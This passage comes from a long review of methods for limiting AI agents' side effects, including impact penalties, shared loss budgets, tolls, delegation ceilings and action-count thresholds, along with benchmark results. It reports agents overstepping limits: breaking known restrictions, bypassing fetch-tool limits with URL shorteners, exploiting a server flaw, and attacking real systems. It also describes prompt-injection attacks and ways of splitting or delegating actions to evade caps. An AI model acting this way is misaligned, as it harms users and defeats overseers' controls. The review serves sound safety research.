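4. having a low impact, measured by a version of AUP for an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world
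5. doing the task

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with gaps between the weights that are large enough to preserve the order. Task utility has to lie between −B and B, so no choice can improve it by more than 2B. If α₄ and α₅ are the weights on impact and on the task, the condition is

α₄ × c > 2B × α₅

where c is an amount of impact between 0 and 1. An impact of c then costs more than the task could ever repay. Take B as 1.5 and α₅ as 1. To make the folder's impact of 0.6 outrank any task result, α₄ must exceed 5. To do the same for the cache's impact of 0.033, it must exceed 90, and the agent then leaves the cache alone too, because doing nothing has no impact at all. Under a strict ordering, the agent can do useful work only if the measure rounds small impacts down to zero or the designer chooses some level below which impact may lose to the task. Choosing that level is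 much like choosing a cap.

Task utility must be bounded here, because otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh any finite weight on the impact penalty, as in the example where deletion earned a reward of 20.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy under these weights waits for approval, keeps the off-switch working, sends only truthful messages and has zero measured impact. If the agent has learned the terms imperfectly, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the errors, and wider gaps between the weights reduce it. The proof for many rounds needs a much stronger assumption, that each gap is larger than everything that could be at stake in later rounds, including the higher-ranked terms. The paper's inequalities can all hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, meaning the agent values the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one.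 The AUP gridworld experiments used 0.996, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan that far ahead. Nayebi lists automatic calibration of the gaps as future work.

### Finding the right level

Naiff and Goel point out that even with a correct impact measure, somebody still has to choose the penalty weight, λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a severe penalty and lowering it until the agent behaves usefully. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ, because it ended the episode and the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1, and in the Box world side effects returned when λ was small.

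On the server, a designer could start λ at 100 and keep halving it. At 100 and 50 the agent does nothing, and at 25 it clears the cache. The designer stops there, with λ still about 28 times higher than the level at which the agent would delete the folder. But if the reward for deletion is 20, the agent's first action, at 25, is to delete the folder. Lowering λ is safe only if a useful action becomes worthwhile before a harmful one does, and the gap between them is wide enough that the designer doesn't skip past it in one reduction.

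The size of the gap depends on the impact measure. Suppose task reward can't exceed 1, a useful plan earns 0.4, and every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the useful plan's impact. As the designer lowers λ, the useful plan becomes worthwhile first, and λ would have to fall to a sixth of that level before a catastrophic plan could beat it. If catastrophic plans had only twice the impact, one of them could become worthwhile first. A designer using this method therefore needs evidence that the measure scores catastrophes far higher than ordinary work.

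In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, where outside overseers score each proposed action against a cautious baseline, Overman and Bayati adjust the weight while the agent works. A program, not the acting agent, calculates the penalty from those scores. It then selects the action with the highest value of utility − λ × penalty, where utility is the acting agent's own score. After the action runs, the program receives a loss between 0 and 1 that represents the harm done, and it updates the weight:

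next λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The user chooses α, the acceptable rate of harm. The rule for updating λ has the same form as the one for a Lagrange multiplier, but uses observed harm in place of cost. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Nine harmless actions therefore offset the increase from one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near one in ten.

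The guarantee, for any number n of actions, is

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the program always selects the baseline. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the second part of the bound is 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

It also requires the overseers to give every other action at least a slightly different score from the baseline. The smaller the difference for harmful actions, the higher λ has to be. If a harmful action's utility advantage is at most 1 and the overseers' scores differ by at least 0.5 in total, a λ of 2 is enough to prevent harm. If the overseers' errors could add up to 0.2, the guaranteed difference falls to 0.1 and the required λ rises to 10. Delays in reporting harm slow the adjustment without changing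 the long-run target, but consistent underreporting would permanently raise the true rate of harm.

In the software-repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced three fixes for each of 300 problems. Under the test's instructions, about half of its most thorough fixes contained a deliberate security flaw. Ten separate calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, and each received the fix and four random files from the project.

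| Setting | Flawed fixes selected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No restraint | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates followed the targets closely even though the overseers saw little. But keeping to the targets greatly reduced performance. Choosing fixes under a 5% target solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than always choosing the least thorough fix. In a further test, the share of sabotaged fixes rose from 20% to 80% and later fell back. During the period of heavy sabotage, the rate of selected flaws was 6.1% with a 5% target, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

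Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a gridworld where an agent harms creatures by walking over them. The creatures are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly equal violation rates of about 22.5%, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62. In two sample runs, the agent with the adjustable weight did less harm in summer (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19), so its total harm was slightly higher. The loss in this test recorded only whether a step harmed any creature, so the controller received the same signal whether a step harmed one creature or several.

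A target rate is also an average, so after a long run of harmless actions, λ drifts down until the agent can do harm again. On the server, the controller would raise λ only after the agent had deleted a folder. Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement a check on each action.

### Do strict limits make agents useless?

The software results support the objection that a strict limit can remove most of an agent's value. The loss was smaller in the text games. In *Pendragon Rising*, for example, a 10% target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the unrestrained reward. The size of the loss seems to depend on how often the best way to do the task is also harmful, so a designer would have to measure it for each kind of work.

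*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to accept some loss. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward's specification contains an astronomical amount of information. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, it can improve on the present state, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". On this view, people should compare a restrained agent with having no agent, because the unrestrained agent's higher reward comes from pursuing a partly wrong goal. The theorem is about limits on capability, so a designer would still have to find a suitable limit on impact.

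Strict limits can also cause harm through inaction. Suppose the server's disk will be full within hours, which would stop nearly all work on it. The three auxiliary goals are worth a total of 3 if the agent does nothing and 30 if it clears the cache. Dividing the change of 27 by the inaction total gives an AUP penalty of 9, compared with 0.033 for the same command on an ordinary day. A cap of 0.1 would stop the agent from preventing the outage, because preventing it makes such a large difference.

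Counting only losses would solve this case, since clearing the cache makes no goal harder to achieve. But in the gridworld tests, AUP with this change no longer kept the agent from disabling its off-switch.

A designer could instead rank preventing harm above everything else. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares lexicographic objectives to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm." An agent with that priority would save the server, but it might also take drastic steps against harms it only suspects. For example, it would have a reason to restrain someone it believes might commit a crime. Naiff and Goel discuss this case and say that the act might have slightly positive value, but the agent should avoid it because its impact is high.

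A third option is to let a person approve an action above the cap. The agent has to wait for an answer, so in the full-disk example this prevents the outage only if an administrator is awake to respond. Approval also takes up a lot of people's time if the agent needs it often.

A strict limit is less of a hindrance if it covers fewer actions. A cap that applies only to destroying data without a backup would stop the agent from deleting the folder but still let it clear the cache, even in an emergency. For a slow build or a misplaced file, which people can fix the next morning, a target rate or a modest penalty is probably strict enough. But the designer has to know in advance which losses are permanent, and any they miss get only the weaker protection.

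## How can a limit cover many small actions and many agents?

A cap on the impact of each action doesn't prevent harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose the second team's folder holds 100 files, and deleting each one has an impact of 0.006 on the attainable-utility measure. A cap of 0.1 would stop an agent from deleting the whole folder in one command, which has an impact of 0.6, but would let it delete all 100 files one at a time. The stepwise inaction baseline doesn't help, because it compares each deletion with doing nothing at that step, when the earlier files are already gone.

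A budget of 0.1 for the whole job would stop the agent after 16 files. But if ten agents work on the server and each has its own budget of 0.1, together they can delete 160 files, more than the folder contains. The limit therefore has to cover each agent's actions over time and the combined actions of all the agents. Four systems from 2026 attempt at least part of this.

### One account for a whole fleet

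Mohammadi's irreversibility budget gives every principal a running account. A principal can be a single agent, the workflow it belongs to, or the organization that owns them all. Software outside the agents sets the charge for each effect e:

c(e) = the γ-quantile of the loss from e that remains after all available recovery

With γ at 0.95, the real loss should exceed the charge only one time in 20.

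When an agent proposes an effect, the software checks the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the organization. It refuses the effect if the charge would take any of them over budget. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three at once, so two agents can't use the same part of the budget. It confirms the charge when the effect goes through and releases it if the agent cancels.

Mohammadi tested the design on a simulated fleet of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate a total loss of $250,000 in a trading day. The company recovered 75% of an order's value on average, but the design charged 52% of the value to the budget, to allow for bad cases. A typical $15,000 order therefore used $7,800 of the budget, although its expected loss was $3,750. During each run, a price alert briefly made every agent 100 times more likely to buy.

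The comparison system limited the size of each order and how often each agent could buy. Its local gates approved every order, and losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared account, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged just under half of it. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the tolerance under the local gates but stayed at the same level under the shared account. The factor of 48 partly reflects the setup, because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the fleet grew twentyfold, and 2.4 × 20 is 48. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss.

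The shared account also limited an attack that split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the local gates. The gates let all of it through, but the account let through $459,000, however small the pieces were. A circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance, was much less reliable. Losses exceeded the tolerance by only 3% when the breaker received loss reports immediately, but reached 2.2 times the tolerance when the reports arrived 50 time steps late.

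The account admitted all the ordinary orders before the alert but only 14% of those during it. Once the budget ran out, ordinary work stopped too, until the next budget period. A single rogue workflow could also use up the budget that other workflows needed. Giving each workflow a smaller budget within the company's total raised an innocent workflow's throughput from 48% to 89%. However, each time the budget renews, a patient attacker gets a new allowance. In a test with three budget periods, an attacker who spread a campaign across them got 72% of it through.

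### When the charges are wrong

The bookkeeping guarantees that total charges stay within the budget, provided the software identifies every agent correctly and all copies of the ledger agree. But real losses stay within the tolerance only if the charges are right. When Mohammadi halved the charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and the ledger did not show it. When the charges were four times too high, the agents could carry out only 5% of their proposed purchases, by value. Overcharging is the safer error because people notice when work stops.

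Charges are harder to set when effects depend on one another. A shared trigger can both prompt more agents to act and make each loss larger. In one test, the price alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. At a charge of 52%, a budget of $250,000 pays for about $481,000 of orders, which would lose about $361,000 at the lower recovery rate. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although every run stayed within budget on the ledger. Raising the charges after the alert worked only if the software detected the change almost at once. With a delay of five steps in a 50-step burst, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was as bad as no detection.

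Charging a quantile of the loss, a measure known as value at risk, can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the ledger charges nothing for it. If an agent takes 25 such actions with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one million-dollar loss is 64%, but the total charge is still zero. Mohammadi notes that the design doesn't depend on this measure. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, would charge $800,000 per action.

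Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out whether agents react together. In one benchmark, an attacker's planted instruction led to the same outside effect in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it. These were separate test runs, so they are only indirect evidence about a working fleet. Still, agents built on the same model and reading the same inbox would probably often make the same mistake.

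### Pricing an action against a safe alternative

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, puts into practice the insurance-style pricing described earlier, which compares each action with a safe default. For a large payment, the default is to draft it for a person's approval. The price, or toll, is

estimated loss from the action − estimated loss from the safe default + a safety margin

The gate lets an action run only if its toll fits within the remaining reserve, and then deducts the toll. Otherwise it runs the safe default or refers the decision to a person. Reading data, adding records and making small payments have a toll of zero. Agents working under the same part of the contract share one reserve.

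Chen proves that if each toll is high enough, total losses stay within total tolls with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence over 100 actions, each toll could be required to cover its action's extra loss with a probability of 99.95%, given everything that has happened so far. The chances of failure then add up to at most 5%, even if the actions are not independent. But the tolls must already account for any dependence between actions. After a price alert, for example, the toll for the next order would have to reflect the alert.

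Pricing each action separately left a loophole. A $500 refund had a toll of 675, so a gate with a reserve of 500 blocked it. But ten $50 coupons each counted as a small payment, and the gate issued all ten for free. Chen's revised contract bases the toll on the running total of payments, E:

total toll = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0)

The first coupon still has no toll, but each later one has a toll of 75, so the tolls on ten coupons total 675, the same as the toll on the refund. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proves more generally that if each toll is the increase in a function of the running total, splitting an amount into smaller actions can't change its total toll.

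Even with this rule, a reserve of 500 would cover seven coupons, worth $350, before the gate refused the eighth. The revised contract therefore also calculates the toll for the whole set before the gate issues any of it. This works only if the gate can identify the coupons as one set. The theorem applies within one account, which here covers one merchant, one customer and one period. An agent that spreads the coupons over several customers could still avoid the toll unless the contract combines their accounts.

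Chen also replayed 360 recorded runs in which agents managed a database. With reserves of up to 5,500, the gate blocked every action that had a toll. A reserve of 6,500 was enough to cover deleting a table, and the agents did so in 53% of runs. The average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 without a gate. A budget evidently gives little protection against a single harmful action whose toll fits within it, so a designer may still need a separate cap.

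In a small live test with three models, a reserve of 500 prevented the loss in all 30 trials. With a reserve of 6,500, two models deleted an in-use table in all five of their trials on that task, and the third did so in two. The damage under a generous budget therefore depends partly on the model.

### Handing on a partly spent budget

An agent close to its limit could evade it by handing the rest of the job to a helper with a new budget. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, prevents this by starting the helper's account with whatever its delegator has already spent. The price of touching a resource depends on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse, and how sensitive the data are, each rated from 0 to 1:

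blast score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. An agent can use a resource only if it has permission and the resource's score fits within the unused part of the agent's ceiling. By default, a helper's ceiling is 70% of the ceiling of the agent that delegated to it.

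Suppose a lead agent has an impact ceiling of 1 and changes a calendar entry, which uses 0.14 and leaves 0.86. It can still change a customer record but not the production database. Its helper has a ceiling of 0.7, and the 0.14 already used counts against that too, so the helper has 0.56 left and can't change even the customer record.

Muruaga proves that a helper can never reach a resource that its delegator couldn't. Permissions and ceilings can only shrink from one agent to the next, and the amount of the budget used can only grow. The proof requires the scores to be consistent along the chain but not accurate, so it would hold even if every score were zero, although the budget would then exclude nothing.

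The theorem also compares each helper only with its delegator, so it doesn't rule out ten helpers each inheriting the same 0.14 and changing a different team document, for a total of 4. Preventing that requires an account that the helpers share, as in Mohammadi's design.

For actions that are dangerous only in combination, such as reading confidential files and sending outside email, Muruaga uses bans instead of prices. The gate keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a banned combination. A second theorem states that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if the gate checks actions one at a time and the list of banned combinations includes, for each forbidden outcome, at least one pair of action types needed to produce it.

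In a benchmark of prompt injections, the bans blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The bans can't stop an agent from reading a file in one session and sending it in another, because each session starts with an empty history. They also do little against attacks that need only a single harmful action the agent has permission to take, 60.4% of which still succeeded.

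On another benchmark, the full system lowered agents' completion rate for the user's task by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and by 13.9 points without it. The security gains came mostly from the bans and from checks against the user's stated task, so they are weak evidence for the budget. Muruaga also ran 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. These scenarios only test whether the program follows its rules, so they don't show whether the scores predict damage.

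### Hard rules and soft thresholds

A prompt injection can also do harm through repetition. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that keeps prompting an agent to restart a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. The paper's system, also called RATION, counts what an agent does during a task and applies two kinds of limit.

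A monitoring program blocks any tool call that breaks a hard rule. These rules come from limits in the user's request, such as "at most three emails", and from a list of tools that agents normally use for that kind of task. Soft thresholds apply to the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile from earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. If an agent's next call would exceed a threshold, the program holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5.

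A threshold of 10 calls therefore rises to 15, 22.5, 33.75 and then 50.6 over four interventions, and ten interventions would raise it about 58-fold. This flexibility is useful because roughly one harmless run in 20 would exceed a given threshold, and a firm limit would stop that work. But the soft thresholds set no maximum, so they reduce harm only if the request to reconsider changes what the agent does next. The request may be enough for an agent that a planted instruction has distracted, but an agent that persists gets a higher threshold each time. A designer could restore a firm limit by requiring a person's approval after, say, the second intervention. Du and colleagues suggest that a system with a user present could ask for confirmation when a call breaks the policy.

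They added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

| Controls in use | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Hard rules on single calls | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Hard rules on totals as well | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| List of approved tools as well | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Soft thresholds as well | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The hard rules accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The soft thresholds stopped most of the remaining attacks, but agents also completed fewer tasks. In the telecom part of another benchmark, DTap, adding the soft thresholds left the attack rate at 6.4%. Across all of DTap, the full system reduced successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%.

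RATION's counts are easy to collect but only loosely related to impact. Deleting the second team's folder and adding a line to a note each count as one call that changes data. An agent could delete the folder with its first call and stay far below the threshold. The count also covers only one task, so 50 agents that each stay within their own thresholds can still do a lot of damage together.

### How the four designs compare

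| | Mohammadi | Chen | Muruaga | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an action | High estimate of the loss left after recovery | Estimated extra loss over a safe default, plus a margin | Score for the resource it touches | One unit per call, plus text processed |
| Where the limit comes from | The organization's tolerance for loss | A reserve set in the contract | An analysis of what damage would cost the business | The user's request and past runs |
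| Dependent effects | Higher charges once the software detects a shared trigger | Tolls that reflect earlier events | Bans on combinations | No separate treatment |
| Agents that share a budget | All those in an organization | Those under the same part of the contract | Those along a chain of delegation | None |
| Guaranteed | Charges stay within the budget | Losses stay within the reserve at a chosen probability, if tolls are high enough | Helpers can reach no more than their delegators | No theorem |
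| Measured | Losses in a simulated fleet | Losses in replayed and live database tasks | Attacks and task completion on benchmarks | Attacks and task completion on benchmarks |

Dependence is a problem even for two deletions on the server. Suppose the second team's folder has one backup. Deleting either copy does little harm while the other exists, but deleting both destroys the data. A fixed charge per deletion would be small both times. Chen's tolls could handle this, because the toll for the second deletion should be far higher, but only if the program that estimates losses accounts for the first. The simpler rule based on a running total would not be enough, because the loss depends on which copies the agent deletes as well as how many.

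Muruaga's gate could ban the combination if it classed "delete a backup" and "delete an original" as different types of action. If it classed both simply as deletions, it would have to either ban any deletion that follows another or allow this combination. In Mohammadi's design, a tool's specification can include hints about dependence, but the experiments didn't test a case like this. Mohammadi calls pricing that accounts for dependence the central open problem.

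The choice of unit also affects how far anyone can trust the total. A program can count the gigabytes on the server that have no backup, and auditors can check its count. It is much harder to put lost data, an outage and a damaged reputation on one scale. Mohammadi suggests that a principal may need a separate budget for each kind of loss, so that an unused allowance for financial loss doesn't let an agent delete more files.

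## Do agents act differently when they are told about likely effects?

A gate or a budget can stop an agent that ignores the impact figure, but a warning works only if the agent changes what it does. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents cross a boundary that nobody has pointed out to them, and how much facts, rules or advice change their behavior.

### Agents without a warning

In *BARC-Bench*, from Scale AI, each agent receives a request from an employee and can search an average of 817 emails, documents, calendar entries and other records. In one task, a manager asks for a meeting to put an employee on a formal improvement plan. The agent is allowed to book the meeting, but if it writes the reason in the calendar, the whole company can see why the meeting was called.

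The benchmark has three kinds of boundary. An explicit boundary is written in the records, for example as a restriction in meeting notes. The agent can find an implicit boundary only by comparing records, such as when two documents that the user calls duplicates contain different decisions. A social boundary is an unwritten expectation, such as keeping personal matters out of public messages.

Each agent attempted each of the 110 tasks five times. An attempt is unsafe if the agent takes any harmful action. Stopping to ask the user counts as safe, so an agent that always asked would get a perfect score. The table gives the share of tasks on which all five attempts were safe. The figures for each kind of boundary are calculated from the paper's counts of failures.

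| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 110 | 72.7% | 37.3% | 23.6% | 9.1% |
| Explicit boundary (61) | 66% | 36% | 23% | 11% |
| Implicit boundary (23) | 78% | 43% | 39% | 13% |
| Social boundary (26) | 85% | 35% | 12% | 0% |

The agents did not reliably respect boundaries even when these were written down. GPT-6 Astra did worse on explicit boundaries than on social ones, although the tasks may have differed in difficulty. The researchers examined one unsafe attempt for each of the 283 cases in which a model failed a task. The agent had failed to find the decisive record in only nine of these attempts. In 121 it had found an explicit restriction and broken it, and in 34 it had treated approval for one action as covering another. In the remaining 119 it did not infer an implicit or social boundary.

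The failures were also consistent across attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no safe attempt on 48% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had none on 54%. If DeepSeek had been equally likely to fail on every attempt, it would have failed all five on fewer than 1% of tasks. Running such an agent again is therefore unlikely to help, but pointing out what it keeps missing might help.

All four models did better on file tasks than on communication tasks. On requests that didn't conflict with a boundary, GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 96% of file tasks and 66% of communication tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 61% and 26%.

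Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every attempt against a list of harmful actions for that task. Three people reviewed 300 of its verdicts. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with their majority 90% of the time. The reviewers could see the verdicts, which may have raised that agreement. The researchers then used the disagreements to improve the judge. Requiring five safe attempts magnifies any remaining errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe attempt in 20, a perfectly safe agent would score 77%.

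The scores don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about two times in three. They also note that most authors and reviewers were researchers and engineers in a US workplace, so the social boundaries partly reflect their expectations.

### Facts, rules and general norms

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents do receive information. They built 550 simulated everyday scenes, each with a goal that an agent could reach by following a social norm or by breaking it. For example, the agent could cross a road at the crosswalk or walk straight through traffic. The agent saw the scene from its own viewpoint and wrote a plan.

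GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned every scene three times. With no cue, their plans followed the norm in 24.7% of trials. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised this to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. In scenes with a private room, stating the rule raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3%. The models were often able to follow the norm but did not do so without a cue.

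Even when given the rule, the models broke it in more than a third of trials. One type of error also became more common: plans that failed because they sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8% of trials with no cue to 21.9% with the specific rule.

Zhao and colleagues then compared more kinds of information, using only Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the agent received | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
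|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad category | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Relevant facts, with no rule | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Cue written by a small model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The facts were a person's description of the important objects and their locations. This is the closest match to an impact report, which might tell an agent who owns a folder and whether a backup exists. These facts tripled compliance, almost to the level achieved with the rule, but the agent reached its goal less often. The general norms, which a program retrieved from a collection of 150,000, barely helped. Nobody checked how relevant the retrieved norms were, so this result may reflect poor retrieval as much as the agent's response to the norms.

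The person who wrote the facts knew which norm each scene tested, so their choice of relevant facts revealed part of the answer. An outside source on the server would have to determine whether the folder's owner, age or size was worth mentioning.

The small model is closer to a realistic source. Zhao and colleagues trained it to look at the scene and suggest the norm that applied, and it was correct in 67% of cases. A badly informed source can be worse than none. When they withheld the image, so that the small model had to guess from the goal alone, the agent achieved the goal and followed the norm in only 15.8% of scenes, compared with 19.5% when it had no cue.

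### Training agents to respect effects

Developers can also train a model to act on information about effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested this with models of up to four billion parameters. Each tool in its simulated office had a declared effect: it computed something, read data, made a correctable change or did something irreversible. The instructions required the model to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, but normally did not identify which tools were irreversible.

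Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 irreversible tool calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on worked examples, it made none. The researchers then tested both versions on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. The untrained version made seven payments, cancellations or refunds without asking, and the trained version made 24. Training had taught the model to ask before using particular office tools, but had apparently weakened its general habit of asking before a purchase.

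A second version of the training put each tool's effect in its description and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples, so that the model couldn't rely on their names. The model trained this way made 19 unconfirmed calls in the shop. The drop from 24 was not statistically significant, although the share of purchases it completed properly, after asking, rose from 32% to 50%. The study did not report how the untrained model behaved when it could see the same labels, so its results don't show the effect of the labels alone.

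Another method trained the model on pairs of good and bad actions. It reduced unconfirmed calls in the shop to five, compared with 24 for a model given the same amount of extra training without the bad examples. But it lowered success on shop tasks from 84% to 67%, a loss similar to the one a strict gate can cause.

Three other small models showed the same pattern. After training, unconfirmed calls rose from one to 45 in the first, from two to six in the second and from two to 39 in the third. This comparison is weaker, because before training these models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks and probably had few chances to make an irreversible call. Larger models may carry the habit over to new tools better, but the study didn't test any.

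### Telling good advice from bad

An agent that reads a warning also has to decide whether to believe it. If an attacker plants a note on the server that reads "old copy, safe to delete", the agent receives it as text, just as it would a true report. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how six models respond to an adviser whose reliability they cannot check.

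The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer in an online marketplace that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. There were only 24 tasks, four of which involved websites. The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which was given the right answer and instructed either to help or to mislead. The acting models were told that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

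Without advice, the models succeeded 71% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to 31%. Doing well without advice gave a model little protection against malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, succeeded on three of the four website tasks without advice but on none with a malicious adviser.

Yet the models could tell the two kinds of advice apart when asked. On a scale from −1 for an action that defeats the goal to 1 for the best possible action, they rated the malicious adviser's suggestions −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate suggestions but tended to trust them without checking. *BARC-Bench* reports a similar result for explicit restrictions, which agents often retrieved but didn't apply.

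Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a reminder to the agent's instructions that a suggestion might be manipulative, and that the agent should follow one only if it believed the suggestion was correct. In the second, a "vigilance harness", a program made the final choice instead of the model. The program prompted the model separately for the action it would take without advice and for an assessment of the adviser's proposed action. It then chose between the two actions by comparing the agent's estimated skill with a trust score for the adviser.

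| Safeguard | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Reminder | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness looks like a clear improvement, but its arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation. If v is the model's rating of the suggested action, the trust score for the first decision works out as

trust = 0.5 + v × |v| ÷ 4

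and the program follows the adviser only if this exceeds the agent's estimated skill. With skill at 0.71, the models' average success rate, v has to be above 0.92. The marketplace and code tasks involve only one decision, so in most of them the program probably just ignored the adviser. That would explain why both results for the harness are close to the 71% that the models achieved alone. When the researchers set skill at 0.2, the program always followed the adviser in those two kinds of task, and success was 0% with malicious advice and 100% with helpful advice.

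Unlike advice, a report on likely effects doesn't recommend an action, but the result still gives designers a reason to deliver impact figures through a channel that outsiders can't write to. Otherwise the agent may accept a false figure or, if it has learned to distrust such figures, disregard a true one.

### Written guidance and live websites

Developers also give their models general instructions about side effects. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, told them to be open about side effects, minimize those that are hard to reverse, and consider whether an action needs approval. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then. It also warns Claude against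 concluding too readily that a safeguard doesn't apply. Like the broad category cue in *NormAct*, both documents remind a model to think about effects but can't contain the facts about a particular folder.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did not show that caution. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

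A restriction is a kind of warning, since it shows the agent that somebody doesn't want it to go further. The fetch tool's limits were supposed to do more than warn, but once Claude had found a way around them, they worked only if it chose to comply. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations rather than rely on better instructions alone, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

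These incidents were selected, so they don't show how often Claude ignores restrictions. An experiment from the previous month tests the effect of information more directly. While investigating security exercises in which Claude had attacked real systems, Anthropic edited one transcript to give stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 recognized that it was more likely to do real damage, but attacked anyway. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, because the exercises instructed the model to attack.

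### When a warning is enough

Warnings make sense where people can easily repair the harm and the source can be specific. If an agent is about to slow the nightly build, telling it so will often change its plan, and when it doesn't, the team loses a night's work. The same success rate is much less reassuring when the loss is permanent. An agent that heeds 95% of warnings and receives 20 has a 64% chance of ignoring at least one.

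Explicit restrictions are the best candidates for a gate, because agents often found such a restriction and broke it anyway, and a program can check many of them without understanding the task. To enforce a rule against deleting the second team's folder, a program needs only the folder's path, and gates built on tool labels already make similar checks. Social boundaries are harder to enforce this way. A program can detect that an agent is creating a calendar entry, but it can't easily determine that the title reveals a colleague's performance problems. Here a specific warning, or a rule that the agent must ask first, may be the most practical protection, even though it will sometimes fail.

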